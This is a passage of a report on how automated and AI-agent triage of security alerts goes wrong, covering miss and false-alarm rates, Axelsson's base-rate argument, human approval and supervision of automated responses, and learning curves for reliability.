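# Error Rates, the Cost of Reliability and Human Oversight in Automated Security Operations

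## How security alerts are handled and what counts as an error

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American not-for-profit research company, calls it the operational focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Some organisations staff their own centre, and others pay a provider that watches many customers at once. Either way, much of the work starts with alerts, which are notices from a detection tool that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. A person or a program then has to decide whether the activity is part of an attack.

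*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed four years of alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with thousands of servers and a security team of nine. The SOC received an average of about 135,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2020 and about 25,000 a day from the end of 2020 to mid-2022, all from a single network-monitoring tool. Because of volumes like these, organisations have let software make more of the decisions about alerts, and since about 2024 they have used AI agents as well. Whether this is safe depends on how often the software errs and which of two different kinds of error it makes.

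### From detection rule to response

An alert begins with a detection rule, a written condition such as "one machine contacts hundreds of others within seconds". Some tools apply such rules to network traffic and others to the logs of individual computers. Their output goes to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores logs and alerts from many sources and lets analysts search them together. The next step is triage, which *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) defines as deciding whether an alert is justified and deserves further investigation. In practice, an alert is either closed as harmless or escalated. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier-1 analysts do the triage, tier-2 analysts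 investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier-3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attackers that no alert has revealed.

Yang and colleagues reconstructed one intrusion from start to finish. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker entered a database server at the supercomputing centre through an account that had no password. No rule matched that login, so it produced no alert. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files and began using the server to probe outside machines. The server contacted 250 of them within five seconds, which matched a rule and triggered the first alert at 03:44. More than a thousand other alerts followed. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off from the network. About an hour later the team confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious, and that evening it blocked outside access to the same database software on other servers.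 Forensic work on a copy of the machine did not begin until late December.

The same attacker had scanned the centre's network on five separate days about a month earlier, setting off five alerts that nobody followed up. In hindsight the scans were early warnings, but at the time they looked like the ones that such a network receives constantly.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

The oldest way to automate triage is to decide in advance what to do about each kind of alert. Many centres write these decisions down as step-by-step instructions called playbooks, and software can carry out the simpler steps. The supercomputing centre did this in 2020 with a router that automatically blocks addresses whose behaviour matches high-confidence patterns. The router handled 44.9% of the alerts in the later period without an analyst, leaving nearly 14,000 a day.

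Fixed rules are predictable, but they take no account of context. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, one of whom had a customer in the furniture trade. A rule against database attacks raised an alert every time this customer sold a drop-leaf table, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. An SOC can close each such alert or write an exception into the rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triage, which acts on the alerts a rule produces, from narrowing, which permanently changes the rule itself. An attack that falls under an exception never raises an alert, so no count of triage errors includes it.

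A trained classifier replaces the hand-written decision rule with a statistical model fitted to past alerts and what analysts did with them. *CORTEX* (2025) cites AACT, a system that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. The weakness of this approach is that the training data can include analysts' mistakes. If analysts wrongly closed an alert about a real attack, the model is trained on that alert as an example of a harmless one.

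Classifiers also work from whatever evidence a fixed procedure supplies. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish older automation from AI agents, which it treats as large language models with access to search tools. An agent reads the alert, runs a query and uses the result to choose the next one, until it reaches a verdict. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a commercial version. The agent makes a first assessment and ends the investigation if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise it looks up addresses and files in threat databases, reconstructs which program started which, and plans further searches from what it has found. It then gives a verdict, a confidence level and an explanation, on average after 60 seconds. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from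 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, Google reported in June 2026 that the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts, but gave no false-positive rates. These vendor figures measure volume and speed and don't show how often the verdicts are right.

### The two errors

All of these systems can go wrong in two ways. They can close an alert that belonged to an attack, or escalate one that was harmless. An invented example makes the measures concrete. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 belong to attacks, and an automated system closes or escalates each one. It misses 10% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalates 1% of the harmless ones. An average day then looks like this, in round numbers:

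| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Each of the six measures below divides one number in this table by another.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | attack alerts ÷ all alerts | 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | closed attack alerts ÷ all attack alerts | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
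| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | escalated harmless alerts ÷ all harmless alerts | 100 ÷ 9,990 = 1% |
| Precision | escalated attack alerts ÷ all escalated alerts | 9 ÷ 109 = 8% |
| Closed-alert error rate | closed attack alerts ÷ all closed alerts | 1 ÷ 9,891 = 0.01% |
| Review load | escalated alerts ÷ all alerts | 109 ÷ 10,000 = 1.1% |

An error rate depends heavily on its denominator. The single missed attack is 10% of the day's attack alerts but about 0.01% of its closed alerts. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 99.99% of the alerts its product closes are harmless, even though the product misses one in ten attack alerts. Precision can also be low when the false-alarm rate is low. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, eleven of every twelve escalated alerts are harmless, because harmless alerts outnumber attack alerts 999 to 1. The researcher Axelsson developed this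 into a general argument about the limits of detection.

The imagined system is selective by human standards. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate incidents, tier-2 analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of harmless alerts, which means a miss rate of 10–15% and a false-alarm rate of 20–30%. The comparison is rough because tier-2 analysts mostly see alerts that somebody has already found suspicious.

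Filling in the table for a real centre requires deciding what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of their later period by cause. Only 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks, which makes attack alerts roughly ten times rarer there than in the running example. Another 27% came from failed attempts, mostly scans. Counting those as attacks would raise the prevalence more than three-thousandfold without any change in the traffic. In the running example, the 10 attack alerts come from intrusions that need a response, and a scan that led nowhere counts as harmless.

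Harmless alerts are also of different kinds. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts distinguish strict false alarms, where no security event took place, from "benign triggers", where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule may correctly report outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run. One analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, but the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers. In Yang and colleagues' data, benign triggers made up 49% of all alerts. Both kinds belong in the table's row of harmless alerts, and escalating either takes up an analyst's time. But better detection rules would remove only the strict false alarms. To recognise a benign trigger, the person or program doing triage needs information about the organisation, such as which servers are about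 to be retired or whether the network team installed a new scanning tool last week.

A miss rate can be calculated per alert or per attack, and a report on real data needs to state which. The database break-in of November 2021 set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts that came from successful attacks over the whole 20 months. A system that escalated everything from that one night and closed the other 13 alerts would have had a per-alert miss rate of about 1%, but it would have missed every other intrusion that had raised an alert. The running example avoids this problem by treating its 10 attack alerts as 10 separate attacks.

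### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example, the system gets 9 attack alerts and 9,890 harmless ones right, so it is 99.0% accurate. A program that closes every alert unread would be wrong 10 times a day and right 9,990 times. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the working system's, even though it would catch no attacks. Tsegai and colleagues warn that review load can mislead in the same way; such a program would reduce it to zero.

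Reliability engineers often count "nines", where 99% correct is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine means a tenfold cut in errors. In alert triage, the term is meaningful only if the type of error is specified. Cutting the example's miss rate from 10% to 1% reduces missed attacks from one a day to one every ten days, but analysts still see about 110 alerts daily. If the false-alarm rate is cut from 1% to 0.1% instead, analysts see 19 alerts a day rather than 109, and the system still misses one attack a day. Accuracy rises from 98.99% to just 99.00% in the first case and to 99.89% in the second, which is still slightly below the accuracy of closing every alert.

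### Who finds out about each error

According to *SIR-Bench*, a missed attack lets the attacker keep access and possibly steal data or spread to other machines, whereas a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. The two errors also differ in who learns of them. An analyst investigates a false alarm, finds nothing, closes it and, if the same rule keeps misfiring, complains or changes the rule. Precision is easy to track because people already look at every escalated alert.

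Tsegai and colleagues note that a wrongly closed alert may receive no further review, so the attack behind it can proceed undetected. The centre may learn of the attack later, when the intruder triggers another rule or the stolen data turn up, but no routine process tells whoever closed the alert about the mistake. Yang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 24% of the alerts they studied and acknowledged that these might include attacks the team had missed. To learn its miss rate, a centre has to check for misses deliberately, for instance by re-examining a sample of closed alerts or planting harmless imitations of attacks.

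This difference would be expected to push a SOC towards closing too many alerts, since its staff feel the effects of every false alarm but of few misses. But analysts at outside providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass many doubtful alarms on to customers because they fear being fined or looking incompetent.

Even with a miss rate of zero at triage, a centre could fail to stop an attack in two ways that the table does not cover. Some attacks never raise an alert. Yang and colleagues could compare 11 successful attacks with the alert data, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of them. Other attacks raise an alert that triage handles correctly but people then ignore. Before the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a detection tool found the malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.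 Bangalore's triage made no error, as this report uses the term.

### Approval and supervision

Software can also act on its verdicts. Organisations keep people involved through human approval, where a person must agree before the system acts, or human supervision, where the system acts while a person watches and can intervene.

Microsoft's security products offer both approval and supervision. The company's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a "semi-automation" setting that requires approval. The software identifies a malicious file and proposes a remedy, such as removing it, and the proposal waits in a queue for someone to approve it. If nobody answers within seven days, the proposal lapses, as if someone had rejected it. For supervision, Microsoft offers a function that temporarily cuts a computer off from the network when the analysis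 indicates with high confidence that an attacker is using it. Staff can lift the isolation at any time once they have investigated. If nobody responds, a file awaiting approval stays where it is, while an isolated computer stays cut off until the isolation expires.

Microsoft recommends full automation, and reports that customers who use it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings. This vendor figure does not show how many removals were mistaken. Government advice is more cautious. In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised that AI agents should get human approval before taking any high-impact action, and that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

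Closing an alert is hard to place in this scheme. A centre could reasonably leave it to supervision, because it seems minor and anyone can reverse it. But a wrongly closed alert has no one to report the mistake, as the owner of an isolated computer would by ringing the help desk. Requiring approval for every closure would send all 10,000 alerts back to the analysts. Under supervision, the analyst who checks the system's work in the running example would have to find one attack among 9,891 closed alerts a day.

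## Theory: how the rarity of attacks limits a detector

In the running example, eleven of every twelve escalated alerts are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows that any detector of rare events faces the same difficulty, and illustrates it with a medical test. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and that one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a far higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

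### Bayes' rule applied to alarms

Let p be the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Of everything the detector examines, a share p(1 − m) consists of attacks that it flags, and a share (1 − p)f consists of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. For the running example, it gives 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%.

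Axelsson applied the formula to an imagined network with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer. Its computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to attacks, a prevalence of 0.002%. Axelsson had no good data on how often intrusions happen, so these figures are assumptions. The table shows the precision that follows from them.

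| Miss rate | False-alarm rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 12% | 58% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |

Even if a detector catches every attack and flags only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. The table also shows that precision depends far less on the miss rate than on the false-alarm rate. Raising the miss rate from zero to 30% lowers precision from 67% to 58%, while raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold lowers it to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits a detector's performance.

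That conclusion depends on how many false alarms people will put up with. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

### How the required false-alarm rate falls with prevalence

Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-alarm rate that still achieves a chosen precision P:

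f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − m) × [(1 − P) ÷ P]

When attacks are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and f is almost exactly proportional to p. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate must fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. The next table shows the required rates for a detector that misses 10% of attacks.

| Prevalence | Required for 50% precision | Required for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
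| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 90 |
| 1% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 990 |
| 0.1% (running example) | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.002% (Axelsson's network) | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The system in the running example has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, which would have to fall elevenfold for half of its escalations to be real attacks. If the system caught every attack, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%.

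Prevalence also falls when a network grows and the number of attacks does not. McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) critiques tests that an MIT laboratory ran for DARPA, the American defence research agency. It points out that as the network grows, the false-alarm rate must fall in proportion just to keep the operator's workload constant. DARPA's target rate was 0.1%, which at Axelsson's prevalence means 1,000 false alarms for every 20 true ones.

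In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a longer version of the argument, Axelsson compared the required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, but Axelsson doubted that their results would hold on real networks. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher judged that the best rates had improved about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

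Recent work still accepts the argument. *The Exclusion Ratchet* credits Axelsson with showing that noise in the alert stream is structural rather than a matter of rule quality. This goes slightly too far, since better rules do lower f, but they cannot change the rarity of attacks, which determines how low f has to be.

### What to count

The most serious objection is that a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means little unless we know what is being counted, and Axelsson admitted to having "somewhat skirted the issue". The papers group the million records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, which gives one false alarm and two true ones a day. If the detector instead judged every record separately with the same error rate, it would raise 10 false alarms and 20 true ones, and the formula would still give a precision of 67%. But the 20 true alarms would come from two intrusions, while the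 10 false ones might be unrelated. An analyst who investigated case by case would then find an attack in 2 cases out of 12, or 17%.

Larger units make the required false alarm rate look easier to meet. If the detector judged each user's whole day and two of 24 users were under attack, one false alarm a day would be a rate of 1 in 22, but the analyst's workload would be the same as at 1 in 100,000 events. A larger unit helps only if the detector uses the extra evidence in it. A detector that flagged a user whenever any single record looked suspicious, and again wrongly flagged 1 record in 100,000, would still flag seven or eight harmless users a day. Axelsson advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, a ratio that does not depend on the unit.

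McHugh proposed that the unit should be the data a detector uses to reach one decision. This is the packet for a program that searches single packets of network traffic for suspicious text, and the connection for one that follows a whole connection. Applying a rate to the wrong unit can produce absurd results. Erbacher applied a typical published false-positive share of 0.37% to the packets entering a large network, about 120 million an hour, and got some 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher acknowledged that the problem is less severe for connections than for packets. By comparison, 37% of large enterprises in a survey quoted in the same paper actually received more than 10,000 alerts a month, which is about 14 an hour.

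Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some divide false alarms by all harmless items, others divide them by all alarms, and a few give the formula for the miss rate. The system in the running example has a false alarm rate of 1%, 92% or 10% under these three definitions, respectively.

Even for a single attack, prevalence varies greatly with the data source. One of the test networks in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* underwent an eight-day simulated attack. The attack caused 2 of about 130,000 network alerts, but 51 of the 1,819 alerts from Windows logs. By the scaling rule, a triage system working on the Windows alerts could have a false-alarm rate more than 1,800 times higher than one working on the network alerts and achieve the same precision.

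Averaging prevalence over many attacks can also mislead. In the data of Yang and colleagues, a database break-in accounts for nearly all the attack alerts, and the only two other attacks raised 12 alerts and 1 alert. Without the break-in, the prevalence drops from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 1.1 million. A system meant to catch quieter attacks like the other two would therefore need a false-alarm rate about 86 times lower than one based on the overall prevalence.

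### Several alerts from one attack

Axelsson's formula treats every item separately, but an attack that raises several alerts gives the detector several chances to catch it. If a system has a 10% chance of missing each alert, independently of the others, it misses all the alerts from a three-alert attack only 0.1% of the time. A SOC could then tolerate a stricter threshold, which would miss more single alerts but produce fewer false alarms.

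However, the misses are unlikely to be independent. The system might misread a whole attack, for instance by mistaking the attacker for an administrator, and close every alert it raises. If such errors account for half of the 10% miss rate, the system would miss 5% of three-alert attacks, fifty times as many as if the misses were independent. Extra alerts from the same attack would hardly reduce this figure.

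Yang and colleagues' data suggest how such a failure could happen. Of the 1,101 alerts from the database break-in, 1,069 reported the compromised server trying to log in to outside web servers. A system that classified this behaviour as harmless would have closed all 1,069 through one mistake. One of the two smaller attacks raised only one alert, so a system that wrongly closed that alert would have had no other chance to detect the attack.

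One alert can also be evidence for another. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* tested scores that rank an alert partly by what else has fired on the same machine. The researchers measured the probability that a random attack alert ranks above a random harmless one. Averaged over eight datasets, ranking by severity alone gave 0.72 and the best combination of scores gave 0.92. This is a large gain, but at 0.92 an average of 8% of harmless alerts still rank above an attack alert, which would be about 800 alerts on a day like the one in the running example. The datasets were also easier than most real alert streams, since attack alerts made up between about 0.5% and 98% of the total.

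Part of the gain came from including later alerts. When the score was based only on earlier alerts, as it must be if a SOC wants to judge each alert on arrival, the average fell to 0.75. Waiting for more evidence is therefore an alternative to a better detector, though the attacker keeps working in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats how long to wait before acting on a signal as an optimisation problem and derives a solution. In its simulations, a simplified version of the waiting policy did better than acting after a fixed number of signals.

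### Filtering in stages

McHugh reports another criticism of Axelsson, that an error-prone detector doesn't have to examine all traffic. A simple first filter could discard traffic that cannot carry an attack, leaving a smaller set in which attacks are less rare. McHugh partly agrees and suspects that such a filter could be almost 100% accurate. But the filter saves work only if the detector would have raised false alarms on the discarded traffic. Otherwise the detector raises the same number of false alarms on less traffic, so its false alarm rate is higher.

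The precision of one stage is the prevalence at the next. Each stage multiplies the ratio of attack alerts to harmless ones by (1 − m) ÷ f. Suppose the running example gets a second filter with the same error rates as the first, a 10% miss rate (m) and a 1% false-alarm rate (f).

| | Attack alerts left | Harmless alerts left | Precision | Attacks missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% | 0% |
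| After the first filter | 9 | 100 | 8% | 10% |
| After the second, if errors are independent | 8.1 | 1 | 89% | 19% |
| After the second, if half the false alarms deceive both filters | 8.1 | 50.5 | 14% | 19% |

If their errors are independent, two ordinary filters together have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, but the share of missed attacks nearly doubles. Most of the benefit disappears if the filters make the same errors. In the last row, half of the first filter's false alarms also get past the second, and precision reaches only 14%. For precision to stay above 50%, no more than about 7 of the first filter's 100 false alarms could be shared errors.

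Experience with other software gives little reason to assume that failures are independent. Engineers sometimes run several separately written versions of a program so that one can make up for another's faults. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this practice by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that it improves reliability somewhat, but that the versions cannot be assumed to fail independently and the degree of dependence is hard to assess. Benchmark tests have begun to measure how much the failures of AI agents overlap.

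Two filters are especially likely to make the same mistake when both lack the same information. Yang and colleagues traced 2.7 million alerts to outside security firms that were testing or auditing the supercomputing centre's network with its agreement. The firms' scans resembled an attacker's, so a second filter with the same view of the traffic would probably have repeated the first one's mistake. A list of the firms' addresses would have identified all these alerts as the result of authorised work. A second stage is therefore most useful when it has information that the first lacked.

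Real filters also tend to remove too little to raise the prevalence of attacks much, since a tenfold rise requires removing 90% of the harmless alerts. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, describes a SOC where filtering and removing duplicates cut thousands of alerts a day to hundreds, roughly a tenfold reduction. At the supercomputing centre, even a perfect filter for every known failed attack and benign trigger would have raised the prevalence only about fourfold, to 1 in 3,100.

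### The cost of precision and the attacks missed

Bayes' rule gives the false-alarm rate that a SOC needs, but not what the SOC must give up to reach it. The easiest way to lower the rate is often to raise the detector's threshold, so that it flags only the clearest cases and misses more attacks. Suppose the SOC in the running example did this, and the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.01% while the miss rate rose from 10% to 50%. Precision would rise from 8% to 83%. Analysts would see about 6 alerts a day instead of 109, but the detector would miss five attacks a day instead of one.

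Axelsson also calculated the probability that an item is harmless when the detector does not flag it. The result was close to 100% whatever the miss rate, and Axelsson saw "no cause for concern". But this probability is 100% minus the closed-alert error rate, and on the imagined network it would be 99.998% even with the detector switched off.

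## Theory: what each tenfold cut in errors costs

Raising the threshold to cut false alarms causes more misses in real detectors too. In *EMBER* (2018), which introduced a public dataset for testing malware detectors, one neural network missed 2.7% of malware at a false-alarm rate just under 1%, and 7.8% at a rate just under 0.1%. To cut one error without raising the other, the SOC needs a better detector, and opinions differ on how quickly the work needed to improve it grows. Some engineers expect every tenfold cut in errors to take the same amount of work. Learning curves from other fields suggest that each cut takes many times more work than the one before. Errors may also barely fall until somebody changes the system's design or the information it receives.

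### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy took a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the product was close, but it took many more years. In his five years at Tesla, the team gained "maybe three nines or two nines" and still needed more.

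If this is right, errors fall exponentially with work. If w units of work cut errors tenfold, W units cut them by a factor of 10^(W/w). Going from 90% to 99.99% reliability then takes three times as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

The evidence is one engineer's recollection of one product and includes no measurements of the work or the errors. Even if each nine took the same time, later ones could have required more resources if the team's data and computing grew over those years. Patel objected that self-driving had spent much of its time on basic perception, which today's general models provide from the start. Karpathy doubted that they provide that much. Patel's objection applies only partly to an AI agent that triages alerts, which starts with general knowledge of attacks but knows nothing about the organisation it works for.

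Karpathy limited the claim to jobs where failure does serious harm, and he included writing software because one mistake can open a security hole. Alert triage surely qualifies too, since an analyst or a model can mistakenly close an alert about a real attack.

### Power-law learning curves

A learning curve shows how a system's error changes with the amount of training data. In many areas of machine learning it is close to a power law:

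error = a × n^(−β)

Here n is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and the exponent β determines how steeply the error falls. To cut the error tenfold, n has to grow to some larger number n′ for which (n′ ÷ n)^(−β) = 1/10. Solving for n′ gives

n′ = 10^(1/β) × n

| Exponent β | Data needed for one more nine | For two more nines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
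| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^20 times |

The resources needed for each tenfold cut in errors therefore depend on β. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), most theoretical work predicts an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that the exponents found in large neural networks are below 0.5. The same formula can describe the effect of making a model larger, and *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) found an average exponent of 0.246 across 34 studies of model size. At that value, a tenfold cut in errors requires a model about 12,000 times larger. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.155 to 0.337, which gives a factor between about 900 and 2.8 million. None of these figures come from alert triage, but they show that a rough estimate of β leaves the resources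 needed very uncertain.

The exponent also differs between methods applied to the same task. In *Scaling Laws in Jet Classification* (2023), six classifiers learned to distinguish two kinds of particle spray in simulated collider data. Each had its own exponent, and the classifiers' ranking changed five times as the training set grew. A SOC that compares two products after a short trial could easily choose the one that will improve more slowly.

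Power laws don't continue indefinitely. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call them a remarkably consistent finding, but say they apply in an idealised limit and break down when data or computing power is scarce. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), networks that estimated numerical values followed a power law up to about 29,000 examples, then deviated from it.

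One common reason is a floor, meaning error that remains however much data one adds. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits curves of the form aN^(−b) + c, where N is the amount of data and c is the floor. Suppose b is 0.5 and a SOC wants to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%. It needs 100 times the data with no floor, 361 times with a floor of 0.05%, and about 8,300 times with a floor of 0.09%. If the floor is 0.1% or higher, no amount of data is enough. In triage, the floor would include attacks that look exactly like legitimate work in the evidence the system receives.

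### How rare cases produce the curve

Hutter's paper offers a simple model of where a power law might come from. Every case belongs to a type, and type i turns up with probability θᵢ. The learner remembers the correct answer for every type it has seen and fails on every type it has not. After n examples, the probability of an error on the next case is

E(n) = Σ θᵢ × (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the probability that the next case is of type i, multiplied by the probability that none of the n examples was.

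Suppose first that there are m types, all equally common. The error is then (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n/m), and each nine takes about 2.3 × m further examples. With 1,000 types, that is 2,300 examples. The model therefore gives Karpathy's constant amount of work per nine when a job consists of a fixed list of cases, none much rarer than the others.

The result changes if the types follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few types are very common and a long tail of others are rare. Word frequencies in ordinary text are the standard example. In the model, the type at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The curve follows in three steps:

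- After n examples, the learner has almost certainly met the types much more common than 1 in n, and almost certainly not met those much rarer. The error is therefore roughly the combined probability of all types rarer than 1 in n.
- The rank at which a type's probability falls to 1 in n grows in proportion to n^(1/(1+α)).
- The combined probability of all types beyond rank k shrinks in proportion to k^(−α).

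Substituting the second result into the third gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)), so β = α/(1 + α). For example, β is 0.5 when α = 1 and 0.25 when α = 1/3. The next table shows the case α = 1.

| Error | Examples needed | Types at least as common as 1 in n |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 5 |
| 1% | 4,800 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 480,000 | 540 |

To cut errors tenfold, the learner must know ten times as many types. The rarest of these are a hundred times rarer than the rarest it needed to know before, so it needs a hundred times as much data.

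Suppose the miss rate in the running example followed this curve, and the SOC identified and learned from all ten of its daily attacks. The miss rate would fall to 10% in 5 days and 1% in 16 months, but reaching 0.1% would take about 130 years. Real centres have far fewer attacks to learn from. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only three attacks raised alerts in 20 months. At that rate, it would take 27 years to see the 48 attacks needed to reach a 10% miss rate.

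A company with many customers can pool their data. *SOREL-20M* (2020), another public malware dataset, reports that commercial malware models train on tens to hundreds of millions of samples. Pooling works well for malware because a malicious file is malicious on any computer. It helps less with alerts whose meaning depends on the organisation, such as a scan that may be authorised.

The paper describes the model as "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", mainly because the learner only memorises. A real system may recognise a new attack from its resemblance to an old one, so that one example covers many types. A power-law curve also does not prove that the data have a Zipf tail. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained networks on random walks through artificial graphs and found power laws even where the data had no power-law structure. In the model, a tail of rare cases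 is enough to make each additional nine of reliability require many more examples, but the formula for β may not hold elsewhere.

### When errors fall in jumps

Hutter's smooth curve is an average over many possible training histories, and a SOC has only one. In a single history, the learner's error falls in steps, each time it encounters a new type of case. If a type it has never seen makes up 2% of cases, the error stays at 2% or more until an example arrives, and then drops.

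*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) found something similar when it retrained several detectors that learn the normal behaviour of industrial plants, using less and less data each time. On two of three datasets, all the detectors did almost as well with about half the data. With even less data, their performance dropped suddenly, which the paper attributes to the possible loss of some specific event from the training set. This also makes it hard to judge in advance whether a new installation has collected enough data.

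Changes in the available information can produce much larger jumps. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested triage models on 74,909 real alerts that analysts had already judged. Two of the models looked for unusual alerts using seven simple facts about each, including the category the SIEM had assigned. The two models ranked groups of similar alerts, and the share of harmless alerts in the top 32 groups was only 4% for one and 1% for the other. Without the category, the figures were 88% and 87%.

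Some of that gain may be circular. The category alone agreed almost perfectly with the analysts' verdicts, so the analysts may have been relying on it, or past verdicts may have shaped the SIEM's categories. The paper recommends auditing for this before deploying the models.

Better information can also reduce the data needed for each further tenfold cut in errors. In *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extra input features reduced a classifier's error from 1.7% to 0.8% on a dataset of the same size. At the original exponent of about 0.4, the same improvement would have taken six to seven times as much data. The exponent also rose to about 0.5, so a further tenfold cut would take 100 times as much data instead of about 316 times. The software company Elastic likewise reports a gain from giving its triage system more context.

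A change of design can have the same effect. *DeepWeave* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) combined a neural network that detects intrusions with automatically derived rules about network traffic. With only 50 labelled examples of each kind of attack, the best combination had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, against 7.5% for the network alone. Even with 10,000 examples of each kind, the network alone had a rate of 1.2%. The comparison overstates the benefit of the rules, however, because the researchers derived them from more data than the 50 examples.

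Sudden drops in the error rate are compatible with a power law, because more data moves a system along its learning curve, while new information or a new design moves it to a different curve. When a SOC's error rate has stopped falling, it makes sense to look first for a cause that the remaining errors share, such as a missing log or an unknown list of authorised scanners. More examples of the same kind would not remove such a cause.

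### Learning curves measured in security

Researchers have measured a few learning curves for malware and network attacks. One of the most complete comes from Saad and colleagues, who trained their neural network without the rules on benchmark traffic:

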